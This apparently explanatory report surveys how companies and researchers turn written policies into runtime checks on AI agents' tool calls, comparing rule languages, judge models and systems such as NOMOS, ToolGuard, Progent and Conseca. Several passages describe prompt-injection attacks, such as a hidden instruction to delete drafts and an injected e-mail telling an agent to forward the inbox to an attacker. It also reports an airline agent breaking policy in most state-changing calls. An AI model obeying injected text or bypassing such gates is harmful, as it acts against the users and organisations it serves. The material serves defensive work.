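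A team can also have a language model generate program code for each tool. Code can express almost anything, including rules that Dogwood can't, such as AWS's example of denying wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays. This flexibility makes code hard to analyse, and AWS cites side effects and programs that never finish as reasons against it. Yu and colleagues describe two systems that address these problems. One, by Zwerdling and colleagues, regenerates the code until it passes tests derived from examples that a model wrote. The other, VeriGuard, proves that the code satisfies a formal contract, but at runtime it uses a language model to map the agent's data onto the code's arguments, so the proof doesn't cover that step.

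Winston and colleagues, whose work Yu and colleagues also describe, turn policies into logical constraints and run a solver on every call. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. If a fact is missing, the result depends on what the designer has the solver test. The system refuses the call if the test is whether it could violate the policy, and allows it if the test is whether it could comply.

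| Form | Can express | Analysis before use | Cost of a decision | If a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Conditions on the call and supplied facts | Yes, by automated reasoning | Linear time in common cases | Rule ignored: safe for permissions, unsafe for prohibitions |
| Rego | The same, with richer answers | Mainly tests | Depends on the rule | Rule gives no result, so the default applies |
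| Dogwood | Also order, counts and sums within a session | Syntax and tool names | Also a search of the session's history | No matching event, so a "forbid unless" rule blocks |
| Datalog over an event graph | Also chains of cause | Contradictions and redundant rules | A query over the graph | A missing link hides the data flow |
| Guard code | Almost anything | Tests, or proofs against a contract | Depends on the code | Depends on the code |
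| Solver constraints | Logical and numerical conditions | Yes, by the solver | A solver run | Depends on how the check is framed |
| Judge model | Anything a sentence can state | Trial runs only | A model call | The model may infer it from the conversation |

Speed is rarely a reason to choose one fixed form over another. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision for their gate, which is Python code that checks named predicates. Joshi and colleagues' logic engine responds in under 10 milliseconds, including network time. It also treats every exception and timeout as a denial, which is a sensible default for any of these forms.

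### Rules that stay in plain language

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, keep the rules in English and do not translate them into a policy language. Each time the agent's model proposes a tool call, a judge model compares it with the company's written rules and with what the user asked for. The comparison with the user's request is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message. It has no option to escalate the call.

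*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send e-mail and delete drafts. Its one policy restricts unreleased quarterly results to the company's own addresses until the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". An e-mail to the controller passes, but the policy check denies one addressed to an outside investor and copied to a personal Gmail account. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. The intent check denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

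A fixed rule could check the addresses but not whether a message contains unreleased results, so it would have to either block all outside mail or let through results pasted into an ordinary message. Fixed rules are also a poor fit for the deletion, because the agent has a legitimate tool for deleting drafts and only the user's request shows whether this deletion is wanted.

Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. It recommends reviewing them in dry run mode, its name for log-only mode, before enforcing them, and using the policies alongside other controls. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that in dry run mode the engine evaluates every call and logs its verdict and reasons but blocks nothing, so the team can see which calls a rule would have blocked and reword it. A clean dry run is weaker evidence than it would be for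 fixed rules, because the same call may get a different verdict later. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed model responses, so the agent has to call its model without streaming.

The compliance team still needs to be precise when it writes rules in plain language. Google Cloud's guidance on wording advises against "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours" because the tool has no matching argument, "angry" is subjective and the hours have no time zone. The same guidance shows how a judge can take a missing fact from the conversation. In its example, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user types that her manager, a vice-president, has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval. This may be acceptable for a trusted employee, but the retailer's user is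 a customer, and a judge that reasons the same way would let her approve her own $900 refund.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a research version of the same approach. A language model reads an application's design documents, picks out the sentences that state security rules and sorts them by whether they define acceptable or unacceptable inputs or outputs. Another model checks the result, and the system adds examples from the documents to form a "policy tree". The system then turns the tree into two prompts, one for judging the agent's inputs and one for judging its outputs. Security engineers review the prompts before use. A model given these prompts classifies each input or output, and the system allows it, blocks it or raises an alert based on that classification.

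Kholkar and Ahuja tested the prompts on two internal company applications, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each. GPT-4o classified 70 to 73% of the inputs and 68 to 71% of the outputs correctly, and the smallest model scored about 40% or less. The researchers consider this useful as a first line of defence, with people reviewing ambiguous cases. It would be unacceptable as the only check on refunds, because even GPT-4o got roughly three decisions in ten wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would probably do better, but the rules were also incomplete. The best model they tried for extraction found 53% of the requirements that engineers had identified for one application and 19% for the other.

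### What a judge costs

Yu and colleagues compared their gate with a judge on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The judge was their reimplementation of PolicyGuard, which turns a policy document into a checklist for each tool and then has a model read the whole dialogue before every call that would change something. Over 250 simulations, the judge required 347 model calls. The average simulation took 37.1 seconds with the judge, 21.3 with the gate, and 20.1 with neither. The agent's task success did not differ significantly between the judge and the gate. With a judge model that ran locally, however, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32% under the gate.

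These figures come from the makers of the competing gate, and a faster judge would shrink the difference. A wait of about 16 seconds per conversation may also be tolerable for a refund. The accuracy findings are harder to dismiss. While auditing their own measurements, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls that a fixed checker had also assessed. The two disagreed on 77. In 30 of those, the judge got facts in the transcript wrong, for example by ruling that bookings made 23 hours earlier were too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. The fixed checker was wrong in 3. In another 43, the two interpreted the policy differently, for example on whether one "yes" covers several announced changes.

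### Using both

This division of errors suggests that a clause that depends on numbers, dates or the order of events should be a fixed rule, because a judge adds cost and mistakes with no benefit over the rule. Google's material is inconsistent on this. Its documentation for semantic governance illustrates the judge with a $75 refund limit, and a sample log entry shows the judge using 1,859 tokens on a refund verdict, partly to confirm that an order number has the right length. But Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a refund agent from Google that enforces its transaction limits with fixed checks outside the model.

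A judge is worth its cost when a clause depends on what a text means and a fixed rule would block far too much or far too little. Because the judge is a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, it should be able to refuse calls that the fixed rules permit but never to permit calls they refuse. Its mistakes can then block legitimate work or miss a violation, but they can't allow a refund above the fixed limit. Running the fixed rules first also saves money, because the judge never reads the calls they refuse. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, the Gemini agent uses both methods to check the commands it runs, with a rule-based fast path and a vetting loop that uses a language model.

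A single rule can also combine fixed logic with a probabilistic check. One of AWS's Dogwood examples rejects a dispute filing if a separate content check finds, with a confidence of at least 0.2, that the description contains a US Social Security number. The threshold and its consequence are fixed, and only the detection is probabilistic. The retailer could treat clause 5 similarly. A fixed rule would allow e-mail only to the authenticated customer's address on file, and a judge would read each message that passed and refuse any that contained another customer's details. Refunds would never go to the judge.

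## Translating written requirements into rules

Once the clauses are sorted and a rule language is chosen, someone has to write the rules, each with a condition, an effect and a list of the tools it applies to. The source sentence rarely supplies all three. For example, "Confirm changes with the customer" doesn't specify a tool or define "confirm" and "changes" in terms a gate can check. In several research systems and in AWS's product, a language model drafts the rules, while ordinary software restricts what it can write and checks the result. The systems differ mainly in how much freedom the model has and in what a person can review afterwards.

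### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS, the system from Yu and colleagues, gives the model very little freedom. It compiles a policy document in four passes, and only the second uses a language model. The first, PARSE, splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from. In EXTRACT, the model proposes rules for each clause. RESOLVE checks the proposals against the tools' input schemas, and MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules with a report of every rejection and repair. A finished rule has five fields:

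(id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

A rule's type is either FORBIDDEN, which blocks a call while the predicate is true, or PRECONDITION, which blocks a call until the predicate is true. The rule's last field holds the source sentence word for word. When the gate blocks a call, it returns the rule's ID and that sentence to the agent, so anyone reading the log can also see which requirement caused the block.

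The model can only write "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list, and a table converts that condition into a rule type and a predicate. For example, "block when the booking is basic economy" gives a FORBIDDEN rule, and "block when the user has not confirmed" gives a PRECONDITION rule. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and in one domain some of them blocked the case the policy permits. Yu and colleagues report that this kind of reversal disappeared once they introduced the fixed list. The model can still pick the wrong condition from the list, however, and that can also reverse the meaning of a clause.

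Their worked example is a sentence from an airline's policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified":

1. PARSE isolates the sentence as one clause.
2. In EXTRACT, the model proposes to block `update_reservation_flights` when the booking is basic economy.
3. The table turns this into a FORBIDDEN rule with the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`.
4. RESOLVE confirms that the predicate and the tool both exist, that the tool accepts the `reservation_id` the predicate needs, and that no other rule makes a contradictory demand of the same tool.
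5. MATERIALIZE writes the rule:

(AIR-AUTO-FBD-03, FORBIDDEN, {update_reservation_flights}, cabin_is_basic_economy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified")

Yu and colleagues found that even in this simple example, the rule blocks more than its clause prohibits. This mistake is easy to make when a rule covers a whole tool. If the tool also handles a change that the airline allows on a basic economy booking, the rule blocks that change too.

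A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. NOMOS therefore runs EXTRACT five times and takes a majority vote on each combination of type, predicate and tool. If all five runs apply a rule to one tool and only two also apply it to a second, NOMOS keeps the rule only for the first. On the airline policy, the five runs produced 79 candidates, which were reduced to 10 rules. The compiler merged 42 duplicates, the checks in RESOLVE removed 24 candidates, and only 3 lost the vote. Voting can correct an error that appears in one run out of five, but not one that the model makes every time it reads a sentence.

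### What a person still has to prepare

Someone first has to write the fixed list of predicates. Each predicate needs a small piece of code that decides whether it is true, and notes on which tools can make it true and which arguments it reads. Yu and colleagues wrote 34 predicates for the three domains of their customer-service benchmark. This work is needed once per domain, and the model then matches clauses to predicates and tools.

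The invented retailer would need predicates for authentication, the customer's agreement, a supervisor's approval and the refund limits. A person would probably write the $200 into a predicate such as `refund_over_200`, so the model would never have to handle the number. But a clause can only become a rule if the list has a predicate for it, because the compiler rejects any condition it doesn't recognise. Whoever writes the list therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which requirements the gate can enforce.

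A person also has to supply the policy. One of the two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used has no written policies, so they wrote a page for each of its four settings. They had to revise the banking page because it interfered with legitimate tasks. It required a separate confirmation from the user, but those tasks consist of a single instruction, so the user had no chance to confirm. An organisation whose procedures assume a human clerk should expect similar problems.

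### Guard code with examples to review

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system built at IBM Research. Its model writes program code instead of using a fixed list of conditions, and the reviewer gets plain-language examples to read.

In the first stage, a model reads the policy document and writes a set of entries for each tool. For an airline, the entries for `cancel_reservation` cover the cancellation policy's 24-hour window, its insurance condition for cheaper tickets and its requirement for explicit confirmation. Each entry has a name, a description, the passages it came from, and examples of requests that comply with the policy and requests that violate it. A compliance officer who can't read Python can still see when an example has been mislabeled as compliant or violating.

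The second stage turns those examples into tests and has a model write a guard function for the tool. If type checking or a test fails, the model gets the error and tries again until everything passes or it runs out of attempts.

Zwerdling and colleagues measured the two stages separately. For the first, one of them mapped the airline policy to its 14 tools by hand, and two others reviewed the mapping. They then compared the passages each model chose with those in the mapping. Precision is the share of the model's passages that belong, and recall is the share of the right passages that it found. GPT-4o reached 0.88 precision and 0.77 recall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.82 precision and 0.57 recall. They care more about recall because an expert can remove a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one.

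Appending an unrelated company's retail policies to the document lowered GPT-4o's F1 score, which balances precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.65. This supports AWS's advice to trim source documents first.

For the second stage, the researchers wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change data. The best code generator, GPT-4.1, passed 82% on average when a person had decided which sentences applied to which tool, and 75% when GPT-4o had. Most of the loss therefore came from writing the code. These are 2025 results, and current models would probably do better. Guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed, which the researchers attributed to invented code that stopped a guard from finishing.

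### Rego pipelines and what their tests measure

Other systems write rules directly in a policy language. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline from Apple that produces Rego. It first splits the text into single statements and replaces pronouns with what they refer to. For example, "Nurses may read prescriptions but they may not change them" becomes "Nurses may read prescriptions" and "Nurses may not change prescriptions". A model then extracts six components from each statement: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The pipeline checks these against the organisation's list of valid values, has the model write the Rego, compiles it, and generates and runs tests.

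The pipeline was given 485 access control statements from ACRE, an established dataset. It accepted 389 as real policies, and 371 of those compiled. In tests, 305 of the 371 allowed a request they should allow, and 367 refused a request they should refuse.

Those numbers are weak evidence that the rules match the sentences, because the pipeline derives its tests from the same six components as the rule, so an extraction error ends up in both. Suppose the sentence is "Nurses may view test results for their own patients" and the model misses "for their own patients". The rule then wrongly lets any nurse view any result. It still passes the positive test, in which a nurse requests a result, and the negative test, which might have a porter request one.

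A high refusal score is especially easy to get because the generated policies deny by default, so an empty policy would pass every negative test. The positive score depends heavily on how the tests are generated. When simple rule-based tests replaced model-written ones, the same pipeline's positive pass rate fell from 82.2% to 62.1%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most positive failures to the test generator rather than the Rego. That is plausible given the gap, but they report no manual check of the rules. They name correlated errors as a risk and plan to separate test writing from rule writing.

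Their follow-up from September 2026, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, adds a comparison between the pipeline and asking a model for Rego in a single prompt. Both methods used Claude on the same 372 statements. The pipeline produced rules that passed every check for 50.3% of the statements, and the single prompt did so for 15.3%.

Most of that gap comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. It returned a rule for only 77 statements, while the pipeline returned one for 206. The difference was much smaller on the 77 statements that both attempted, where 70 of the pipeline's rules passed the checks and 57 of the single prompt's did. The pipeline also rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the study included only statements for which the dataset's annotations supplied all three. An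 organisation would have to review such rejections by hand.

More usefully, the paper describes the errors that occur when the single prompt does return code, none of which stop the code from compiling. The code often omits an explicit prohibition and relies on default deny, which blocks the action only until another rule permits it. It also drops qualifiers such as "for their team", or turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

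The new pipeline searches the original sentence for two kinds of qualifier, ownership ("their own records") and status ("pending"). If the rule has no matching condition, the pipeline sends the model an error and prompts it to correct the rule. Unlike the generated tests, this check compares the rule with the source text rather than with the model's interpretation of it. With the check, all five ownership statements and all nine status statements produced rules with the right kind of condition. With the single prompt, only two of the ownership statements and five of the status statements did. These samples are tiny, and the check covers only those two kinds of qualifier.

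The tests have become less independent of the rules, because the pipeline now reads the conditions out of the generated rule and adds any missing values to the positive test so that it satisfies the rule. If the model invented a condition, the pipeline adjusts the test to meet it. The researchers acknowledge that "correct" here means that a rule passes these checks, not that it fully matches the policy's intended meaning.

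### Rules drafted from tasks and attacks

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of what the agent should and shouldn't do instead of a policy document. It gives a model the tool specifications, records of legitimate tasks, and records of attacks that used injected text to try to misdirect the agent. The model drafts rules based on a fixed set of facts, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. One of the resulting rules blocks the agent from force-overwriting a GitHub repository unless the task calls for it.

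A model drafts the rules in rounds. After each round, it receives the legitimate tasks that the rules blocked and the attacks they missed, then proposes a small patch within a set limit on changes. A solver then searches for any combination of facts that the rules would allow but a predefined safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model patches the rules again. In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them before the researchers froze them.

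The prompt includes a constraint that evidence from attacks may only remove or restrict the agent's authority, and that new permissions may come only from trusted, legitimate tasks. Any organisation drafting rules from incidents could copy this constraint. Without it, an attacker could cause the policy to grant new permissions. Suppose an injected e-mail tells the refund agent to send an order history to an outside address, and the record of that attack goes to a model instructed to reduce failures. The model might add a permission to send order histories. With the constraint, the attack could make the policy too strict but could not add permissions.

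In the paper, though, the constraint is itself an instruction to a model, and Baracaldo warns against relying on that kind of control alone. Here the solver and the administrator's review provide further checks.

Drafting rules from examples also tailors them to those examples. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent completed 60% of tasks under rules drafted from AgentDyn and 10% under rules drafted from another benchmark. The solver couldn't have caught this problem because it checks the rules against safety requirements, not against the organisation's work. Performance also depended on which model drafted the rules. In a smaller, fully automatic trial, the agent finished 53% of its tasks under rules from the best of three models and about 30% under rules from the other two.

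### Plain-English authoring in AgentCore

AWS has offered plain-English drafting commercially since 2 December 2025, at first as a preview (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). The user describes a rule in English, a model writes candidate rules in Cedar, and the service validates them against the schemas of the tools on the customer's gateway. The service also uses automated reasoning to flag candidates that permit too much, permit too little, or contain a condition that nothing can satisfy.

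The example requirement in AWS's guide, which resembles the invented retailer's clause 2, lets the user "refund-agent" process refunds below $500. The generated rule checks the username in the login token, identifies the refund tool by its name in the gateway, and requires `context.input.amount < 500`.

According to the guide, every sentence should state who may act, what they may do, and when. It marks "Allow processing refunds under $500" as incomplete because it doesn't say who may process them, and it warns against "A or B and C" because it can be read two ways. A model may simply pick an interpretation where a careful colleague would ask what was meant.

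In August 2026, AWS extended the service to Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls. AInauten News' *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) dates the launch to 6 August. Users can now supply a whole policy document. According to AWS, the service splits it into rules that each state one requirement, sets aside those Dogwood can't express, translates the others, and validates the translations with Dogwood's command-line tools. If validation fails, the service returns the error messages to the model for a limited number of further attempts.

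It is sensible to set aside inexpressible requirements before translation, because a model that has to translate everything may turn one into a valid rule that enforces something else. The retailer's clause 6, on treating complaints sympathetically, should be set aside. So should an instruction to redact a Social Security number from a note, because the gate can refuse a call but can't edit it. The user gets back both the set-aside requirements and the translated rules, with the rules next to the sentences they came from. A requirement that the first step overlooked would be in neither group, so the team should still compare both with its own list of clauses.

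AWS's examples are also good practice for reviewing rules. One sentence allows refunds only during business hours, 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, and only for amounts of $2,500 or less. The service turns it into a single `permit` rule with conditions on the time and the amount. Both conditions match the sentence, but a `permit` rule can't enforce "only". If the retailer's $200 rule were also in place, for example, the agent could still pay small refunds at midnight. AWS says that a rule that limits something should become a prohibition, but this example doesn't follow that convention.

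AWS states that validation doesn't confirm that a rule matches what its author meant, and leaves that judgement to the owner of the document. Its command reference recommends reviewing generated rules and testing them in log-only mode before production. According to the same reference, the service deletes generated rules after seven days unless someone turns them into policies, so a slow review may have to start again. The post on Dogwood authoring gives no error rates.

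### How translations go wrong

The errors fall into five classes. The nurse case in the table comes from *Structured Decomposition*. The others come from Yu and colleagues, who found most of them before the rules went live.

| Error | Case | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | "Check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on requests while a bill is overdue | Blocks the only legitimate use of the tool |
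| Lost condition or exception | "The assigned nurse" became any nurse | Permits too much; a lost exception to a prohibition blocks too much |
| Wrong tool | A confirmation requirement covered eight airline tools that only look things up | The agent asks permission to check a flight's status |
| Invented condition | A rule required authentication for all 14 tools of an airline agent that has no authentication tool | Blocks every call |
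| Omitted clause | A retail policy restricted where refunds may go, and the compiled policy had no rule for it | The gate lets the calls through |

People soon complain about errors that block too much, but not about missing restrictions. Errors in the wrong-tool class can either block too much or leave a restriction out. In the retail domain, the confirmation rule that Yu and colleagues compiled didn't cover the tool for changing a user's address, so the agent could change addresses without asking.

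The gate in NOMOS runs any call that no rule blocks, so omitting a prohibition from the rules allows any call that only that prohibition would have blocked. If the gate denied calls by default, the omission would matter only when some permission covered the call.

A model that translates requirements into rules can omit many more rules than it gets wrong. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement*, which presents the AgentSpec rule language, evaluates rules that a model wrote for embodied agents such as household robots. Yu and colleagues cite its results as 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. If both figures count individual rules, then for every 100 rules the agents needed, the model wrote about 71 correctly, missed 29, and added about 3 wrong ones. Even a perfect review of the roughly 74 written rules would catch only the wrong ones, so the 29 missing rules would go unnoticed.

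The imbalance is common enough that a review should start from the list of clauses. For each clause, the reviewer looks for a rule or a written reason why there is none, and only then reads the rules themselves. The imbalance isn't universal, since GPT-4.1-mini had nearly equal precision and recall in Zwerdling and colleagues' test of matching passages to tools.

### Two refund clauses, one translated wrongly

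Suppose the invented retailer's refund runbook contains these two clauses:

- Issue a refund only after the customer has agreed to the amount.
- Do not refund personalised goods unless they arrived damaged.

A correct Cedar translation of the first is:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.facts has confirmed_refund &&
  context.facts.confirmed_refund.order_id == context.input.order_id &&
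  context.facts.confirmed_refund.amount == context.input.amount
};
```

Because the clause contains the word "only", the rule is a prohibition with an exception. The gate sets `confirmed_refund` from the customer's own message. The rule compares both the order and the amount, so the customer's agreement to $140 for a kettle doesn't cover $180 for a toaster. Without the line with `has`, Cedar would ignore the prohibition whenever there was no recorded agreement.

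For the second clause, suppose the model drafts this:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.facts.order_is_personalised };
```

The model left out the runbook's exception for damaged items, so the draft blocks a refund for a customer whose engraved kettle arrived broken. The draft still compiles, names the right tool and correctly blocks a refund on an engraved mug that the customer no longer wants. Tests generated from the draft's own components would miss the error, because they would try only a personalised order and an ordinary one, and both would pass.

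It is an easy exception to lose, because none of the agent's five tools reports damage. A system like NOMOS might have no choice. Each of its rules has one predicate, so if the fixed list contains `order_is_personalised` and nothing about damage, the plain prohibition is the closest rule the model can propose. Someone has to add the missing fact first, for example by having support staff record `damage_confirmed` after looking at a photograph. The rule can then include the exception:

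```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.facts.order_is_personalised }
unless {
  context.facts has damage_confirmed &&
  context.facts.damage_confirmed
};
```

The gate must also supply `order_is_personalised` for every refund. If that fact is missing, Cedar ignores this prohibition as well, and the customer gets a refund for the unwanted mug.

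## Drafting rules from past behaviour and from the task at hand

Written requirements leave out much that a gate could usefully enforce. The invented retailer's clauses don't stop its agent from looking up 400 customers in an hour or issuing refunds at 3 a.m., because nobody thought to forbid it. A team can draft such rules from recordings of the agent's normal work, or draft new ones from each task somebody gives the agent. Recordings suit an agent that does one narrow job all day, as the refund agent does. Drafting from the task suits a general assistant that may book a flight and later sort e-mail, because a fixed policy loose enough for both jobs would stop few attacks on either.

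### Learning a policy from recorded runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Ben-Gurion University that learns a policy during a staging phase, a trial period in which users give the agent only legitimate work. The system records the model's prompts, reasoning and outputs, which contain the tool calls and their results. It then writes a separate policy for each tool and each agent, because a research assistant and an IT support agent, for example, read different files for different reasons.

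The system first builds a graph of permitted call sequences. It draws an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run, and at runtime each call must continue a path in the graph. In the paper's example, a research agent lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them, and then searches the internet. The system would block a search if the agent hadn't read a file first.

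Next, the system groups similar calls to the same tool. It converts each call into 150 numbers, of which 144 encode the call's text, including the model's reasoning, the tool's input and the result. The other six are measurements such as the time of day and the length of the prompt. Calls with similar numbers form a cluster. For a travel agent, calls that mention "New York" and "Chicago" might end up in a cluster of US cities, so the policy doesn't have to list every city.

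Each cluster then becomes a rule. For measurements, the rule takes its limits from the recorded values. For text, the software looks for shared beginnings and endings and drafts regular expressions, which are patterns that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. A language model merges the drafts into a smaller set. The finished policy allows a call exactly when

(the graph contains the path to this tool) and (the call fits the pattern and limits of at least one cluster).

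People can read these policies, and they should, because the paper's own sample seems to contain a mistake. It lets a research agent read files between 07:33 and 20:25 if the path matches

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

Abaev and colleagues describe this pattern as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI. But the last of the three alternatives, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces, so the pattern as printed also accepts `./HR/salaries.txt`. A reviewer can catch such errors by testing the rule on a few inputs it should reject.

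### How well the learned policies worked

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, a research assistant that e-mails summaries and an IT support agent. For each, they generated 100 legitimate inputs, used 60 for the staging phase and kept 40 for the test. They added 10 bad inputs per application, with wrong values or instructions meant to misdirect the agent.

The policies caught 18 of the 20 bad inputs, missing two in the IT application. They also wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 legitimate ones. Four of those had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four led the agent to make a sequence of calls it hadn't used during staging. In another 6 legitimate cases, the agent's model hallucinated a detail, such as the name of a nonexistent file, and the gate stopped it. The researchers reasonably count these separately, since the agent would probably have failed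 anyway, but a user would still have seen 14 of the 80 legitimate requests interrupted.

The detection figure is harder to interpret. The bad inputs the paper prints are fairly obvious, such as an e-mail address with two @ signs and a complaint about a slow computer that ends with a command to list all domain users. A well-formed address belonging to an attacker would be a harder test. The legitimate inputs include a Gmail address, and a pattern that accepts it might also accept an attacker's Gmail address.

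The number of recorded runs also matters. The learned pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text after 10 runs but was much more specific after 60. A team that ends the staging phase early may therefore get a policy that looks complete but restricts very little.

### What recordings leave out

A recording of what an agent did doesn't show what it was allowed to do. Suppose the invented retailer records its refund agent throughout March, and the largest refund that month is $185. A rule that takes its limit from the largest recorded value would refuse a $190 refund, which clause 2 permits. Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs from the policy, either by setting a minimum frequency or after a manual review. If March instead included two refunds of about $900 that a supervisor had approved, a minimum frequency of three would exclude both, and the learned policy would treat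 an approved $900 refund as abnormal.

More recordings help with everyday variation, but not much with a product recall that happens once in three years. The researchers acknowledge that covering every legitimate input is impractical and that rare ones may fall outside the policy.

The opposite error, permitting actions that should be forbidden, is more dangerous. The method assumes that nothing improper happens during staging, but an agent can break the rules without anyone attacking it. The airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested without a gate broke them in most of its state-changing calls. A policy learned from those runs would treat changing a booking without the customer's confirmation as normal. Requiring a minimum frequency makes this worse, because it removes rare legitimate actions and keeps common violations. Checking the recordings against the rules drafted from documents,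 and discarding any run that breaks them, would remove the violations those rules cover, but not violations of requirements that nobody has turned into rules.

Recordings also contain planning errors by the agent's model, and Abaev and colleagues report that these errors lead to worse policies. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, such errors spoiled 24 legitimate runs of the research assistant, up from 4.

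Learned rules are most useful for details the organisation's documents don't cover, such as working hours, folders, volumes and the usual order of calls. They can also reveal permissions the agent doesn't need. If the refund agent never changes an address in a month of recordings, the retailer should ask why it has `update_address`. Customers may just rarely move house, so someone who knows the work has to decide whether to remove it.

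### Writing a new policy for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy whenever a user gives the agent a task. In the paper's main example, the user asks an assistant to follow the instructions in an e-mail with the subject "TODOs for the week". At first, the policy-writing model is given only this request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows one action, searching for e-mails with the sender and subject given in the request.

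The e-mail asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. One of the recent e-mails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, but no rule allows `send_email`, so the gate blocks the call. The injected text might also lead the policy-writing model to propose a rule that allows the call. That proposal would need approval, because Progent applies an update automatically only if a solver shows that the update permits nothing new.

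The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while injected instructions try to divert it. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup accepted every proposed expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. With only the initial policy, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so the policy drafted from the request alone provided most of the protection.

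*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a stricter system from Google that writes the policy before the agent starts and doesn't update it, so nothing the agent reads during the task can change it. The model that writes the policy receives only the request, the tool documentation and trusted context, which is information the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, trusted context includes file and folder names and users' e-mail addresses, but not the text of any e-mail.

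For example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work e-mails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca forbids deleting e-mail and allows sending it only from Alice, to a work address, with "urgent" in the subject. Each rule comes with a rationale in plain English, which a user can approve in advance or an expert can audit later. The expert has to compare each rule carefully with its rationale. According to the rationale in this example, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the rule's pattern accepts any text that contains `@work.com`, including `eve@work.com.example.net`.

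More trusted context can let the model write a narrower policy, but every item it reads is also a possible route for an attack. If the model knows the addresses of Alice's team, it can restrict e-mail to those people instead of the whole company. However, Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an e-mail address is long enough to contain an instruction.

They tried the prototype on 20 file and e-mail tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model:

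| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 |

The researchers also planted an e-mail that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one in which the user had asked the agent to act on urgent e-mails. This is a small demonstration with invented tasks and an old model, but it shows why a rule may need to depend on the task. Forwarding the messages was wrong when the user only wanted her mail sorted, but it was arguably what she wanted when she asked the agent to act on urgent e-mails.

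Conseca can't tailor a policy to actions that depend on what the agent will read. If a user asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy-writing model has no information about those tasks, so it has to leave the policy loose or block the work. Progent can update the policy once the tasks are known, but then somebody has to judge whether each expansion is legitimate. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it can allow e-mails one at a time without detecting that the agent is sending hundreds.

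Both systems trust the user. That suits a personal assistant but not the refund agent, whose users are customers. A customer's request can show which order the agent should work on, but it can't set the refund limit.

### "Pay the bill, like last month"

Yu and colleagues compared policies drafted from requests with rules compiled from a document. They ran Progent's public code and their own gate, NOMOS, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine 16 user tasks with 9 attack goals. They ran each combination twice, for 288 attacks in total, and each user task three times without an attack. Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, served as both the agent and Progent's policy writer.

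| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, rules from a document | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

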